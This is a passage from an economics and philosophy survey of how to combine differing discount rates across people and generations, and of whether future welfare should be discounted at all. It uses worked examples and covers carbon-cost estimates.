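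A binding plan also has to hold even though it gives later committees a reason to break it. By year 100, the fund in the example has grown to about $505 billion, and the plan allows $5.6 billion a year in spending. A committee that could start again with equal weights would immediately raise that to $9.9 billion.

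## Which rules for combining views lead to a low social rate?

When people discount at different rates, no compromise between them can be efficient, time-consistent and the same at every date. Several economists have therefore weakened the usual efficiency condition, which requires the planner to follow any preference shared by everyone alive now. Their weaker conditions lead to very different social rates. To compare them, suppose three people have pure rates (ρ) of 0%, 1% and 4% a year.

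### Asking every generation

Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, include the preferences of people who are not yet born. Under their condition, the planner must prefer one policy to another if every person in every present and future generation does. This constrains the planner less often than the usual condition, because more people have to agree.

In the model, each person lives for one period, cares about what later generations consume, and passes their tastes and discount rate on to a successor. The planner uses one constant discount rate and gives some weight to every person in every generation.

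Suppose Anna and her successor care only about forests, and Ben and his successor care only about roads. Anna weights the next generation's forests 0.8 times as much as today's, and Ben weights the next generation's roads 0.4 times as much as today's. The planner counts forests and roads equally. A policy removes 7 units of forest today, adds 10 in the next generation, and adds 0.1 units of road in each generation.

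| Who judges the policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Anna | -7 + 0.8 × 10 + 0 = +1 |
| Anna's successor | +10 |
| Ben | 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = +0.14 |
| Ben's successor | +0.1 |
| Planner with a factor of 0.6 | -0.42 |
| Planner with a factor of 0.9 | +1.1 |

Everyone wants the policy, but a planner whose patience lies between Anna's and Ben's rejects it. A planner more patient than both has no such problem with the reverse kind of policy, which gives to people today and takes from the next generation, because not everyone would want it. If a policy gave Ben 7 more units of road today and took 10 from the next generation, Ben would favour it but his successor would object.

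The general argument takes four steps:

1. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, a planner who meets the condition maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, in all generations, with no negative weights.
2. Let λ be the planner's weight on Anna, d_A her discount factor for the next generation and d the planner's. Today's forests matter to the planner only through Anna, so their weight is λ.
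3. The next generation's forests have a weight of λd. Of this, λd_A comes through Anna, so the direct weight on her successor is λ(d - d_A).
4. This weight must be positive if the successor is to count, so d must exceed d_A. The same holds for every family, so the planner must be more patient than the most patient person.

With a factor of 0.6, the planner would have to give Anna's successor a weight of -0.1, treating the successor's welfare as bad. With a factor of 0.9, the weights are 0.05 for Anna's successor and 0.25 for Ben's. The planner makes up for Ben's neglect of the next generation by giving its members more weight.

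When a person's discount rate changes with the delay, the relevant rate is the one it approaches over long delays. Someone who halves the weight of everything after today and then discounts at 1% a year has a long-run rate of 1%. If people are present-biased in this way, a planner whose discount rate is above the lowest long-run rate may pass the test over a short horizon but fails it once the horizon is long enough.

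### How much depends on differences in taste

The result requires people's utility functions to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. Feng and Ke call this the generic case, because almost any small change to identical tastes produces it. If Anna and Ben both valued total spending the same way, Ben would vote against losing 7 units today to gain 10 later, and the planner would only have to be more patient than Ben.

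For a finite horizon, Feng and Ke also treat the cases in between. The planner finds the least patient person within each group that shares the same tastes, and must be more patient than the most patient of these. For the three people at 0%, 1% and 4%, the limit on the planner's rate is therefore:

- 0% if all three have different tastes
- 1% if the people at 0% and 4% share the same tastes and the third person differs
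- 4% if all three share the same tastes

A tiny difference in tastes can thus lower the limit from 4% to 0%. This drop looks less dramatic in practice because, when tastes are nearly identical, a planner who discounts at 2% overrules a unanimous preference only on policies that isolate the small difference.

With an endless horizon, the social rate cannot exceed the lowest individual rate, even when tastes coincide. Pakhnin mistakenly applies the looser limit to this case. If a planner who discounts at 2% gives any fixed positive weight to a person who discounts at 0%, that weight will eventually exceed the total weight the planner gives to distant welfare. Over 500 years, the planner can include that person only by giving them less than 1/22,000 of the weight on today's generation.

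Feng and Ke conclude that their result can justify a near-zero rate like Stern's. But their condition only sets an upper limit on the planner's rate. Over a finite horizon, a rate of -5%, which gives later welfare more weight than present welfare, also satisfies the condition. If someone's rate is 0% and the horizon is infinite, no constant positive rate satisfies it.

The limit also depends on counting later people twice, once through their ancestors' concern for them and once directly. Some economists would leave the ancestors' altruism out of the planner's sum. The planner could then weight the generations in any way, and the condition would no longer restrict the rate.

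### Unanimity and the worst case

In *On Multiple Discount Rates* (2018), Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique studied decisions under several discount rates at once. Feng and Ke describe three models from this work, which rank streams of welfare by unanimity, by a weighted average and by the worst case. The weighted average underlies gamma discounting, so its rate falls towards the lowest in the group, here 0%.

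The unanimity model ranks one stream above another only if the first has the higher discounted value at every rate. Suppose a project costs one unit of welfare now and pays off in 100 years. Someone who discounts at 4% accepts it only if the payoff is at least 55 units, while someone who discounts at 0% accepts any payoff above one unit. For payoffs between 1 and 55, they disagree, so the model doesn't rank the project against doing nothing. If the model includes every discount factor between zero and one, no project with an initial net cost is accepted, because someone with a factor close to zero gives almost no weight to later benefits.

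A planner who needs a complete ranking can use the worst-case rule, which values each stream at whichever rate gives the lowest result. That is the highest rate, 4%, for a project with costs now and benefits later, and the lowest, 0%, for one whose benefits come first, as with nuclear waste. The rule therefore makes any change harder to justify, and does not always give more weight to the future. When the status quo is constant welfare, it accepts exactly those projects that nobody opposes.

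Pakhnin reports that a rule which respects unanimous preferences is stationary only if it uses the worst case. Even the worst-case rule is not fully stationary, because delaying a project can change how it compares with another project, though never how it compares with constant welfare.

With only the people at 1% and 4%, a project that adds 5 units of welfare in ten years has a worst-case value of 3.4. A second project, which adds 10 units now and removes 19 in a century, has a worst-case value of 3.0. If both start 50 years later, their worst-case values today are 0.5 and 1.3. A planner who used this rule both times would plan today to choose the second project in year 50, but would choose the first when that year came.

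### Planners who doubt their own views

In *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, Millner (2020) imagines planners who accept that their moral judgements may change. They disagree about how to discount, but all agree on the long-run rate. An earlier version, Millner's *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, has the same structure but a different motive. Its experts avoid imposing their views on people who will disagree with them in the future.

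In the simplest version, planner i values the future as

V_i(t) = u_i(c(t)) + b_i·Σ_j w_ij·V_j(t+1)

Here b_i = exp(-ρ_i) is planner i's one-year discount factor, and V_j(t+1) is next year's welfare as judged by view j. The weight w_ij is how much planner i defers to view j, and each planner's weights sum to one.

Suppose the planners at 0%, 1% and 4% have the same utility function and give every view equal weight. Then:

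1. Averaging the three equations gives an average value V̄ that satisfies V̄(t) = u(c(t)) + b̄·V̄(t+1), where b̄ is the mean yearly factor, 0.9836.
2. Each planner's own value is V_i(t) = u(c(t)) + b_i·V̄(t+1).
3. Each planner therefore uses their own rate for the first year, and then -ln(0.9836), or 1.65%, for every year after that.

Without deference, the planner at 0% gives welfare in 100 years a weight of 1, and the planner at 4% gives it 0.018. With equal deference, the weights are 0.195 and 0.187.

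When the weights are unequal, the long-run discount factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries b_i·w_ij. Each additional year multiplies the planners' weights by this matrix again, which mixes their views until they all discount at the same rate. Millner's online appendix, *Non-dogmatic Social Discounting*, shows that a planner's beliefs about changing their mind are consistent over time only if the chance of moving from one view to another is the same every year.

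The table shows how the long-run rate depends on that chance. These are new calculations for the same three views, and they assume that a planner who switches is equally likely to adopt either of the other two.

| Yearly chance of switching views | Long-run ρ |
|---|---|
| 67% (equal weights) | 1.65% |
| 10% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 1.0% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% |

More doubt about one's own view leads to a higher rate here. Millner proves that the consensus rate approaches the lowest individual rate only as the weight planners put on other people's views shrinks towards zero. Planners who hardly ever change their minds therefore end up with the lowest long-run rate, although they take longer to agree.

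Millner estimates how quickly opinions converge using the views of 173 experts from the survey by Drupp and colleagues, assuming consumption grows at 2% a year. Even if each expert keeps a 90% weight on their own view, the range of discount rates (excluding the top and bottom 5%) shrinks by a factor of more than eight at horizons beyond 50 years. For a project with most of its benefits more than 60 years away, the range of present values shrinks by a factor of about 20.

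These results measure how much the experts agree, but not the rate they agree on. In another new calculation, with equal weights, the mean and spread of the survey replies imply a long-run ρ of about 1.1%, close to the experts' own average.

In a growing economy, the long-run consumption discount rate is the consensus ρ plus the growth rate times the lowest η in the group, because the value of extra consumption falls most slowly under that η. If growth is 2% and one planner has an η of 0.2, growth eventually adds only 0.4 percentage points to everyone's rate. A single unusual view can therefore greatly affect the long-run rate, as in Weitzman's limit.

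Expecting to change one's mind is not a sufficient reason to defer to the later view. Someone who thinks impartiality requires a ρ of zero might expect political pressure to make them more impatient, and regard that change as a mistake to guard against. Millner's theorem gives that person no reason to raise ρ above zero.

### Choosing one person's rate

In *Social discount rate*, Hayashi and Lombardi (2020) propose a condition called consensus Pareto. It requires the planner to prefer one policy to another only if everyone would prefer it both at their own discount rate and at everyone else's. Their reason is that upbringing and social circumstances shape patience, so nobody is fully responsible for their own rate.

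If everyone's discount rates differ and their utility functions are linearly independent, a planner with a constant rate who meets this condition can average people's utility functions but must adopt one person's discount rate. Averaging the discount factors does not meet the condition, for the same reason that a planner with a factor of 0.65 could reject a three-date change that both Constantine and Patience wanted.

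Hayashi and Lombardi then require that the result not depend on who holds which view, and that small changes in people's views change it only slightly. The planner must therefore always use the same position in the ranking of rates. This could be the lowest, the median or the highest, so the social rate for the three people could be 0%, 1% or 4%. The conditions guarantee time consistency but do not favour a low rate, so a planner who wants one needs some other reason to choose a low position.

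Majority voting can select the median discount rate, here 1%, as it does in Millner and Heal's committees, but the result depends on what people vote on. Pakhnin describes a similar procedure that works when people vote each year on what share of a common resource to consume. If they voted on amounts and took later amounts as given, they would have nothing to decide, because this year's consumption would be whatever the later amounts left over.

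A median based on people's private choices may overstate how impatiently they would vote. Pakhnin cites an experiment in which groups of five, deciding by majority, made the patient choice 81% of the time, compared with 42% for individuals. But the members could influence each other, so this does not show that counting votes alone makes a group more patient.

### Averaging yearly factors

In *Perfect Altruism Breeds Time Consistency*, Billot and Qu defend a weighted average of discount factors as the utilitarian choice and reject the idea that society should be more patient than its members. They also weaken the usual efficiency condition because they think some unanimous preferences are spurious.

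Their example is a couple deciding whether to have a child. One partner would enjoy the baby but dreads having an adult child, and cares almost as much about the later period as the earlier one. The other dislikes caring for a baby but looks forward to the adult child, and gives the later period only a tenth of the weight. With equal weights on the partners, the values are:

| | Baby | Adult child | Total at own discount factor | Total at partner's factor |
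|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient partner (factor 0.99) | +1.96 | -2 | -0.02 | +1.76 |
| Impatient partner (factor 0.1) | -1.9 | +18 | -0.1 | +15.92 |

Both partners prefer not to have the child, but each would want it if they used the other's discount factor. Billot and Qu therefore have the planner follow a unanimous preference only if it would still hold after any such exchange of discount factors. This argument depends on patience being separable from the person. If the impatient partner really cares little about the later period, their objection to having the child is not obviously spurious.

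Under this condition, the planner averages the discount factors for each date, so the combined rate falls over time. To keep the rate constant, Billot and Qu apply the condition only to choices between streams that differ at the same two dates. A compromise rate can satisfy this narrower condition, because it can lead the planner to reject a change that everyone wants only when the change involves at least three dates. The planner then averages the yearly discount factors and compounds the result.

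With equal weights, the three people's discount factors for year 100 average 0.46. If the planner instead averages their yearly factors first, the result is 0.9836, which compounds to only 0.19 over 100 years. The planner's rate is then 1.65% at every horizon, the same as the long-run rate of Millner's planners with equal weights. So "averaging discount factors" can give a long-run rate of 0% if the planner compounds first, or 1.65% if the planner averages first.

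### The rules compared

The table gives the long-run pure rate that each rule produces from views of 0%, 1% and 4%, with equal weights where a rule needs them. The last column gives the value judgement that most affects the result.

| Rule | What it requires | Long-run rate | Time-consistent? | Main value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average factors for each date | Follow unanimous preferences of people alive now | 0% | Only if weights shift over time | Every current view keeps a share of the initial weight, however distant the benefit |
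| Intergenerational Pareto, different tastes | Follow unanimous preferences across all generations | Below 0% | Yes | Later people count directly as well as through their ancestors |
| Intergenerational Pareto, same tastes and a finite horizon | The same | Anything below 4% | Yes | The same, but a patient person's weight can be tiny |
| Unanimity | Rank policies only when all rates agree | None | Yes, where it gives an answer | No view may overrule another |
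| Worst case | Use the least favourable rate for each policy | 4% for later benefits, 0% for later costs | Not in general | Avoiding a bad result under any view matters most |
| Nondogmatic planners, equal weights | Defer to every view from next year on | 1.65% | Not in general | Planners should defer to views they do not now hold |
| Nondogmatic planners, 2% yearly chance of switching | Defer a little to other views | 1.0% | Not in general | The same, but one's own view deserves most of the weight |
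| Consensus Pareto | Follow preferences that hold at everyone's rate | 0%, 1% or 4% | Yes | People are not fully responsible for their patience, and one position in the ranking should decide |
| Median | Let a majority decide | 1% | Yes | Current voters have equal power |
| Average yearly factors, then compound | Follow impartial agreement about any two dates | 1.65% | Yes | Every view counts equally in each year's discounting |

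## Should the welfare of future people be discounted at all?

A planner who combines discount rates starts from the pure rates that people alive today hold. Whether any pure rate above zero is justified is a separate question, which philosophers and economists have disputed for more than a century. The dispute concerns only ρ, the rate for discounting welfare, not the discounting of goods.

### Why a date is not a reason

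At a ρ of 2%, a life that starts in 35 years counts for half as much as an otherwise identical life that starts now. In *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) use this comparison to isolate the date of birth, and they can find hardly any serious ethical argument for treating the two lives differently.

The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that from a universal point of view "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". In a 1928 paper, Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. However, he discounted welfare at a constant rate later in the same paper, and he once told friends in Cambridge that the eventual death of everything had a present value of almost nothing.

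In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit disputed the common belief that governments may care less about the remote effects of their policies, such as deaths from escaped radiation. He and the economist Tyler Cowen developed the case in a 1992 essay, *Against the Social Discount Rate*. Two reasons people give for discounting are that distant forecasts are often less reliable and distant people are often richer, but neither is always true, and neither changes at a fixed percentage a year. Cowen and Parfit therefore want planners to account for each reason directly. If a leak in 2226 is as likely as a leak next year and would kill as many people, the later date is no reason to care about it less.

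Nordhaus suggested that Stern's near-zero ρ came from the British utilitarian tradition. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, answers that John Rawls, the most prominent critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, also rejected pure time preference. (The δ in the title is another symbol for ρ.)

### The chance that nobody will be there

The possibility that humanity will die out gives even a planner who counts everyone equally one reason to give future welfare less weight. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant h, the probability that people still exist at date t is exp(-ht). Multiplying welfare at each date by this probability gives the same formula as discounting it at a pure rate of h. Stern's ρ of 0.1% is an estimate of this risk.

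| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 500 years | Expected years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 100 |
| 1.5% | 22% | 0.06% | 67 |

The risk of extinction can justify Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5% only for someone who thinks humanity has a 78% chance of dying out within a century. Anyone who thinks the risk is lower needs another argument for the rest of the rate.

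The risk may also change. If it falls as people learn to prevent catastrophes, the discount rate should fall with it. If nobody knows the risk, the planner can average the survival probabilities across the possible risks, and Weitzman's limit then applies without any dispute about whose values count. Suppose the yearly risk is either 0.1% or 1%, with equal probability. The forward rate starts at 0.55% but falls to 0.11% by year 500, because a world that has lasted that long almost certainly faces the lower risk.

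Discounting for the risk of extinction assumes that this risk is fixed, so it cannot be used to discount the benefits of a policy that reduces the risk. Lowering a permanent risk from 0.1% to 0.09% a year raises humanity's expected future from 1,000 years to about 1,111, and the planner has to count those extra years as a benefit.

*Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* extends the argument to other events that an economic model leaves out and that would affect whether the expected benefits arrive. It mostly supports lower rates than those economists infer from behaviour. Parfit's point still applies to such events, since a war that would destroy a dam might leave a vaccine just as useful, so a single rate for all projects is only an approximation.

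### How much a zero rate can demand

Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, agreed that equal treatment of generations was a reasonable ethical requirement. He rejected a zero ρ anyway, because of how much it can require people to save. His example is an economy in which output is always a fixed fraction r of the capital stock, so that r is also the return on saving. The best saving rate follows in three steps:

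1. Under the best plan, the return on saving equals the consumption discount rate, so r = ρ + ηg. Consumption therefore grows at the rate g = (r - ρ)/η.
2. Capital K must grow at the same rate, which requires saving gK a year.
3. Output is rK, so the share of output that people save is g/r, or (1 - ρ/r)/η.

If ρ is zero, the saving rate is 1/η regardless of how productive capital is. Arrow took η to be 1.5 or less, which implies saving at least two thirds of income. He called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". Ramsey, who derived the formula, also thought the rate was far higher than anyone would normally suggest.

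The table gives the saving rate for a return of 5%.

| ρ | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no best plan | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 65% | 49% | 33% |
| 1% | 80% | 53% | 40% | 27% |
| 3% | 40% | 27% | 20% | 13% |

Arrow tentatively proposed a ρ of about 1%. In his own example, with η = 1.5, this lowers the saving rate only from 67% to 53%, which is still far more than he could have thought acceptable. He would have needed a ρ of about 3.1% to bring it down to 25%.

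A higher η also lowers the saving rate, and it addresses the objection more directly. With ρ = 0 and η = 1.5, consumption grows by 3.3% a year, so people a century from now consume 28 times as much as people today. The plan is harsh because it makes poor people save for rich ones. Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, therefore keeps ρ near zero and recommends an η of 2 to 3, or perhaps more. He thinks Stern's combination of ρ = 0.1% and η = 1 can lead to "bizarre policies". In the table, that combination requires people to save 98% of their income.

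Anyone who uses a high η to justify limiting saving for the future should, to be consistent, also favour very large transfers to poor people today. Dasgupta compares a person who lives on $360 a year with one who lives on $36,000. At η = 2, a 1% loss for the poor person is as bad as a 50% loss for the rich one, and at η = 3 it is as bad as a 93% loss.

The saving rates depend just as much on the assumption that the return never falls as capital accumulates. If returns do diminish, suppose capital earns 30% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and new technology raises consumption by 2% a year. With ρ = 0 and η = 1.5, the interest rate settles at 3% and the capital stock at 3.75 times output. People then save about 26% of output in the long run, including what they need to replace worn-out capital. A ρ of 1% lowers this only to 23%. Dasgupta defends the constant return by counting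 skills, knowledge and natural resources as capital, so that people have to save for technical progress too. How strong Arrow's objection is depends on which of these models is closer to the truth.

Cowen and Parfit replied instead that if we believe no generation has to make more than a certain sacrifice, we should state that limit directly. Discounting misrepresents this belief, they argued, because it also gives less weight to distant deaths that we could prevent with almost no sacrifice.

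### Endless futures

Arrow also used a more abstract argument from Tjalling Koopmans, whose theorem Jackson and Yariv used in their proof. Koopmans showed that a ranking of welfare streams that never end must display impatience if it meets two conditions. The first is continuity, which means that tiny changes in a stream don't cause jumps in its value. The second is sensitivity, which means that a gain at one date with no loss at any other always counts as an improvement.

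In Arrow's example, people cannot store anything, but the first generation gets one chance to invest, and each unit it gives up produces a small benefit every year forever. With ρ at zero, the loss is finite and the total gain is infinite, so however much the first generation has given up, it should give up more, as long as it has anything left.

Chichilnisky and colleagues doubt that Koopmans meant this result to apply to ethics, since he introduced it as a study of how a consumer plans. Their main answer is that humanity will not last forever. They show that a planner can add up everyone's welfare without discounting, apart from the chance of extinction, if two conditions hold:

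- The expected number of people who will ever live is finite. The risk of extinction must therefore eventually outweigh population growth. If the population grew by 0.2% a year forever and the risk stayed at 0.1%, the expected total would be infinite.
- Welfare has an upper and a lower limit. The standard formula with a constant η fails this condition. As Dasgupta notes, it has no lower limit when η is above 1 and no upper limit when η is below 1.

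These conditions remove the logical problem that Koopmans raised, but the objection about excessive sacrifice can still apply when the future is finite. Suppose that the first generation can invest for only one year, that each unit invested returns 0.05 units a year, and that the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%. The people of that year should still give up about 98% of their consumption with logarithmic utility, and 85% with η = 2.

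### Partiality towards one's own generation

Arrow ultimately held that morality does not require people to sacrifice themselves completely to an impartial ideal. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, he thought that each generation may give its own welfare extra weight, while treating all later generations alike. He cited a survey in which people valued lives saved 100 years from now only slightly more than lives saved in 200 years.

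No generation controls what its successors save, so each has to anticipate their choices. Arrow observed that the outcome can look the same as ordinary discounting. Suppose generations last 30 years, investments return 5% a year, η is 2, and each generation counts every later one half as much as itself. In a new calculation for this case, society follows the path that a single planner would choose with a ρ of 1.2%, and saves the equivalent of 38% of its income instead of the 50% it would save if ρ were zero.

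Arrow took this as a foundation for a positive ρ. But it explains only how such generations would behave. A planner who judged a distant benefit by their values would get a very different answer, because each generation gives the people of year 500 half the weight it gives itself, whereas a constant ρ of 1.2% would give them about one four-hundredth.

Dasgupta objects that this kind of partiality is appropriate only in private life. A father may favour his children when spending his own money, but an official deciding climate policy should not favour people merely because they are close to her.

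Mogensen defends a version in which concern falls gradually. Most people accept that parents may, and to some extent must, care more about their children than about strangers. They may care somewhat less about their grandchildren, and still less about each later generation. A man who cares most about his wife does not think that other women have a lower moral status. Mogensen argues that people can similarly favour their near descendants without thinking that being born later makes anyone less important.

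Parfit accepted that people may favour their kin, but denied that this could support a standard discount rate, partly because he thought special relationships make no difference when an act inflicts grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, because most people would think it worse to divert a runaway trolley towards one's own child than towards a stranger.

Parfit's other reason was that nobody should care less about their own descendants than about strangers alive today. A constant rate eventually violates this. At 1.5% a year, a person in 500 years counts 1/1,710 as much as a person today. To justify that, we would have to value one of our own people more than 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen regards as excessive clan loyalty. He suggests never letting the discount factor drop below about 1/500. A planner who started at 1.5% would reach 1/500 after about 417 years and could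 not discount any further.

Kinship also gives individuals no reason to favour strangers alive now over strangers born later. When a rich country chooses between foreign aid today and preventing climate damage in poor countries a century from now, most of its citizens are related to neither group. Mogensen replies that the living generation as a whole can have reasons that no single member has. In his example, two mothers can together save two of three drowning people. Together they have most reason to save their own two children, although each mother is a stranger to the other's child. The next generation is made up of the living generation's children, so humanity as a whole may have a reason to favour it. Mogensen leaves open whether humanity can have reasons of its own.

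The lower limit matters only if the future is very long or very populous. With a constant population and an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, all future welfare at a weight of 1/500 adds up to two years of present welfare. The expected future would have to be 50,000 years long to match one century at full weight. Mogensen accepts that concern for a large enough future population could still require great sacrifices.

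Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, also believe that concern for future well-being should fall over time. They add considerations about equality and the possibility that future people may never exist. Like special obligations, these may well be reasons to treat some distant people differently, but it is hard to see why any of these reasons would weaken by a constant percentage each year.

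### What observed behaviour can justify

Nordhaus inferred ρ from market returns. But a return only determines the sum ρ + ηg, so the inferred ρ depends on the η an economist chooses. Nordhaus used a ρ of 3% with η = 1 in 1994, and later a ρ of 1.5% with a higher η. The inferred ρ also depends on which return the economist uses. Arrow noted that the American government based its official rate on corporate returns, which gave 10% in 1972 and 7% in 1992, while short-term government debt had earned only about 1% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978. With η = 1 and growth of 2%, a 1% return would imply a ρ of -1% under the simple Ramsey rule.

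Market returns are still relevant to public projects, since a government that takes money away from private investment gives up what the investment would have earned. This argument concerns r and the cost of capital, so a person who sets ρ at zero can accept it. Broughel (2017) accepts it in *The Social Discount Rate*, recommending a discount rate of about 7% with a pure rate of zero. He compares each project with an alternative investment and leaves impatience out. He argues that people alive today may dislike waiting a century for a benefit, but the people who receive it will not have waited.

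The case for respecting people's impatience is stronger within a single life than across generations. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations* (2019) compares such impatience to supporting a basketball team. Perhaps neither can be defended rationally, but someone who thinks that morality consists in satisfying people's preferences has to count both. This argument for discounting doesn't apply across generations, because nobody is choosing between parts of their own life.

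### What disagreement among the living adds

If living people disagree about ρ, a planner who combines their views will usually discount the distant future at a low rate. The reasons for this result have little in common with the reasons for giving future people nearly full weight, even though both support a low rate.

When groups consume separately, the combined rate falls because patient groups come to hold most later consumption. This doesn't depend on any obligation to future people. The planner gives very little to the descendants of impatient groups, who are future people too. With pure rates of 1% and 5% and equal welfare weights, the planner counts a unit of welfare in year 200 about 3,000 times as much for a child of the patient family as for a child of the impatient one. Anyone who thinks a person's date of birth is irrelevant to how much their welfare counts should consider their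 ancestors' patience at least as irrelevant.

When everyone shares a benefit, such as a stable climate, the planner no longer favours one family's descendants. But future people still influence the result only through living people's concern for them. A population split between rates of 1% and 7% gives people in year 100 more than six times as much weight as one split between 3% and 5%, although the average rate is the same and the future people's needs and claims have not changed. If everyone's ρ were 5%, the combined rate would be 5% forever.

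The people who will live with the results have no vote. A rule that gives later generations' preferences direct weight, as Feng and Ke's does, can lead to a low rate for a better reason, which is that it includes those generations rather than relying on disagreement among people today.

Averaging also gives weight to impatience, which defenders of a zero ρ think deserves none. If Ramsey was right that discounting welfare arises from a failure of imagination, a planner should leave it out of the average, just as they would leave out a mistaken calculation.

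Cowen and Parfit distinguish the question of who should decide how much a government does for future people from the question of what voters ought to support. On the first, a democrat may argue that citizens pay for public projects and that no official has the authority to dismiss their views. Voters may be entitled to make this decision, and a government may be wrong to overrule them. But the fact that most voters care less about later people does not determine what they ought to support.

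Differences in discount rates can still make a practical compromise easier. People who discount at 5% care very little whether a benefit arrives in year 200 or year 300, so by their own standards they lose very little if patient citizens decide how to divide resources between those dates. They lose more if the government raises taxes now to pay for the benefit. Such a compromise therefore gives patient citizens the most say in how a society divides its distant benefits, and less in how much it gives up today to create them.

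### Uncertainty about which view is right

Disagreement may also matter as evidence that one's own view could be mistaken. A planner who isn't sure which ethical view is correct can assign each one a probability and maximise expected welfare across them. The algebra is the same as for a population with different rates, but the weights are now the probabilities that each view is right. The planner has to accept that the case for discounting might be sound, but doesn't have to respect impatience as a preference.

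Suppose a planner thinks there is a 10% chance that ρ should be zero and a 90% chance that it should be 2%. The discount factor is then 0.1 + 0.9·exp(-0.02t). The zero-rate term makes up 23% of this factor at 50 years, more than half after 110 years and 86% at 200 years. The factor never drops below 0.1, so even a planner who thinks future people probably deserve less weight would have to care a good deal about the distant future.

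This result assumes that both views give the same weight to a unit of welfare today. The planner could instead scale the views so that their weights have the same sum over all dates. With an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, this reduces the zero-rate view's influence relative to the other view by a factor of 21. The zero-rate view then provides more than half of the combined weight only after about 262 years. Neither view determines which scale is right, but both scales lead to the same long-run rate.

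A more serious problem is that extreme views can dominate in the same way. Suppose the planner also assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to the view that ρ should be -1%, which means that later welfare counts for more. After about 460 years, this view has more influence than the zero-rate view. By year 1,000, the planner would count a unit of welfare about 22 times as much as one today, because of a view the planner is almost sure is false.

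The planner could ignore views below some minimum probability, but any cutoff would be arbitrary, and a high one might exclude the zero-rate view too. Acting only on the most probable view avoids the problem, but it can make the discount rate jump suddenly. If the probability of a zero ρ rose from 49% to 51%, the weight of welfare in year 500 would increase by a factor of 22,000. Moral uncertainty is a better reason than averaging preferences to take the distant future seriously, but it supports a particular rate only if the planner can say which views should be included.

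### What a low rate implies for the young and the old today

Generations overlap, so a rule for weighing present people against future people also affects how a planner should treat people of different ages now. In *“Future generations” are already here* (Crooked Timber, 2012), the economist John Quiggin presents this overlap as a conclusive argument against any form of utilitarianism that discounts future welfare. *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate* (Eden, 2023) shows that his argument relies on people not discounting their own future welfare. If they do discount it, a low social rate has an awkward consequence.

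Eden considers a market interest rate of 6% and a social discount rate of 1.5%. The argument links an 80-year-old today to a 20-year-old today:

1. At a social rate of 1.5%, $1 for an 80-year-old now is worth as much as $2.44 for an 80-year-old in 60 years.
2. The 80-year-old in 60 years is 20 now. At an interest rate of 6%, this person can turn 7.4 cents today into $2.44 at age 80, and if they plan their own saving freely, they value the two amounts equally.
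3. A planner who respects that choice must value 7.4 cents for the 20-year-old as much as $1 for the 80-year-old.

According to Eden, $6 for the young person is better than $100 for the old one. The $6 figure is an approximation, and the exact formula gives about $7.40. The planner could treat the two ages equally today and still use an average social rate of 1.5% over 120 years, but would then have to favour the young even more strongly 60 years from now.

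The same conflict appears when a planner divides total consumption between age groups. If people discount their own future welfare at 4% a year, η is 1, and the planner gives every generation equal weight, the best plan gives 80-year-olds a tenth as much consumption as 20-year-olds. This raises the lifetime welfare of every generation that is young when the plan starts or is born later, because people prefer to consume early. If η is 10 instead, 80-year-olds get 79% as much as 20-year-olds.

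Eden lists four responses. A society could accept that it should favour the young, or it could discount the welfare of later generations. It could overrule people's choices about their own saving, as governments already do to some extent when they subsidise pensions. Or it could use different objectives for climate policy, transfers between age groups and personal saving.

Decker, in *Should We Take Everything from the Old to Give to the Young?*, prefers to overrule the choices. He argues that people who neglect their own old age are in a sense harming someone else, and that measured impatience partly reflects limits on borrowing or the risk of dying before the money arrives. Limits on borrowing do not weaken Eden's result, because a young person who cannot borrow gains even more from an extra dollar now, so the planner should favour the young more strongly. Decker's other points are reasons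 not to treat every decision to spend early as a considered judgement about one's own life.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the interest rate. Eden's 6% is a return on capital, which includes a reward for risk, while the people in the model save in safe bonds. If we instead use a safe rate of 2%, the median forecast in the survey by Drupp and colleagues, a social rate of 1.5% makes $1 for the 80-year-old worth about 74 cents for the 20-year-old.

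## How much do these differences change public decisions?

Disagreement about discount rates hardly affects the case for a road repair that pays for itself in five years, but it can completely change the case for cutting carbon emissions, because a tonne emitted today causes damage for centuries. Governments also use different discounting rules, but they rarely give disagreement between people as the official reason for a low long-run rate.

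### A separate carbon price for each person

Dong and colleagues calculate a social cost of carbon for each of 79,273 people in the Global Preference Survey, which measured attitudes to risk as well as patience. The calculation has four steps:

1. They turn each person's patience index into a ρ and each person's risk index into an η, using a scale taken from the economists surveyed by Drupp and colleagues.
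2. They use a model of the economy and the climate to estimate how much damage one extra tonne of carbon, emitted in 2020, does in each later year.
3. They discount this damage at the person's own ρ + ηg.
4. They average the results and compare the average with the figure for one imagined person who has the average ρ of 3.4% and the average η of 2.2.

The imagined person's social cost of carbon is $5.4 per tonne of carbon, while the average over individuals is $30.5, or 5.6 times as much. Dong and colleagues call the difference of about $25 the Weitzman premium. Both figures are low compared with other estimates ($30.5 per tonne of carbon is about $8.3 per tonne of carbon dioxide). This is because people in the model become less vulnerable to climate change as they grow richer, and because the average person in the data is more impatient than the economists whose views most studies use.

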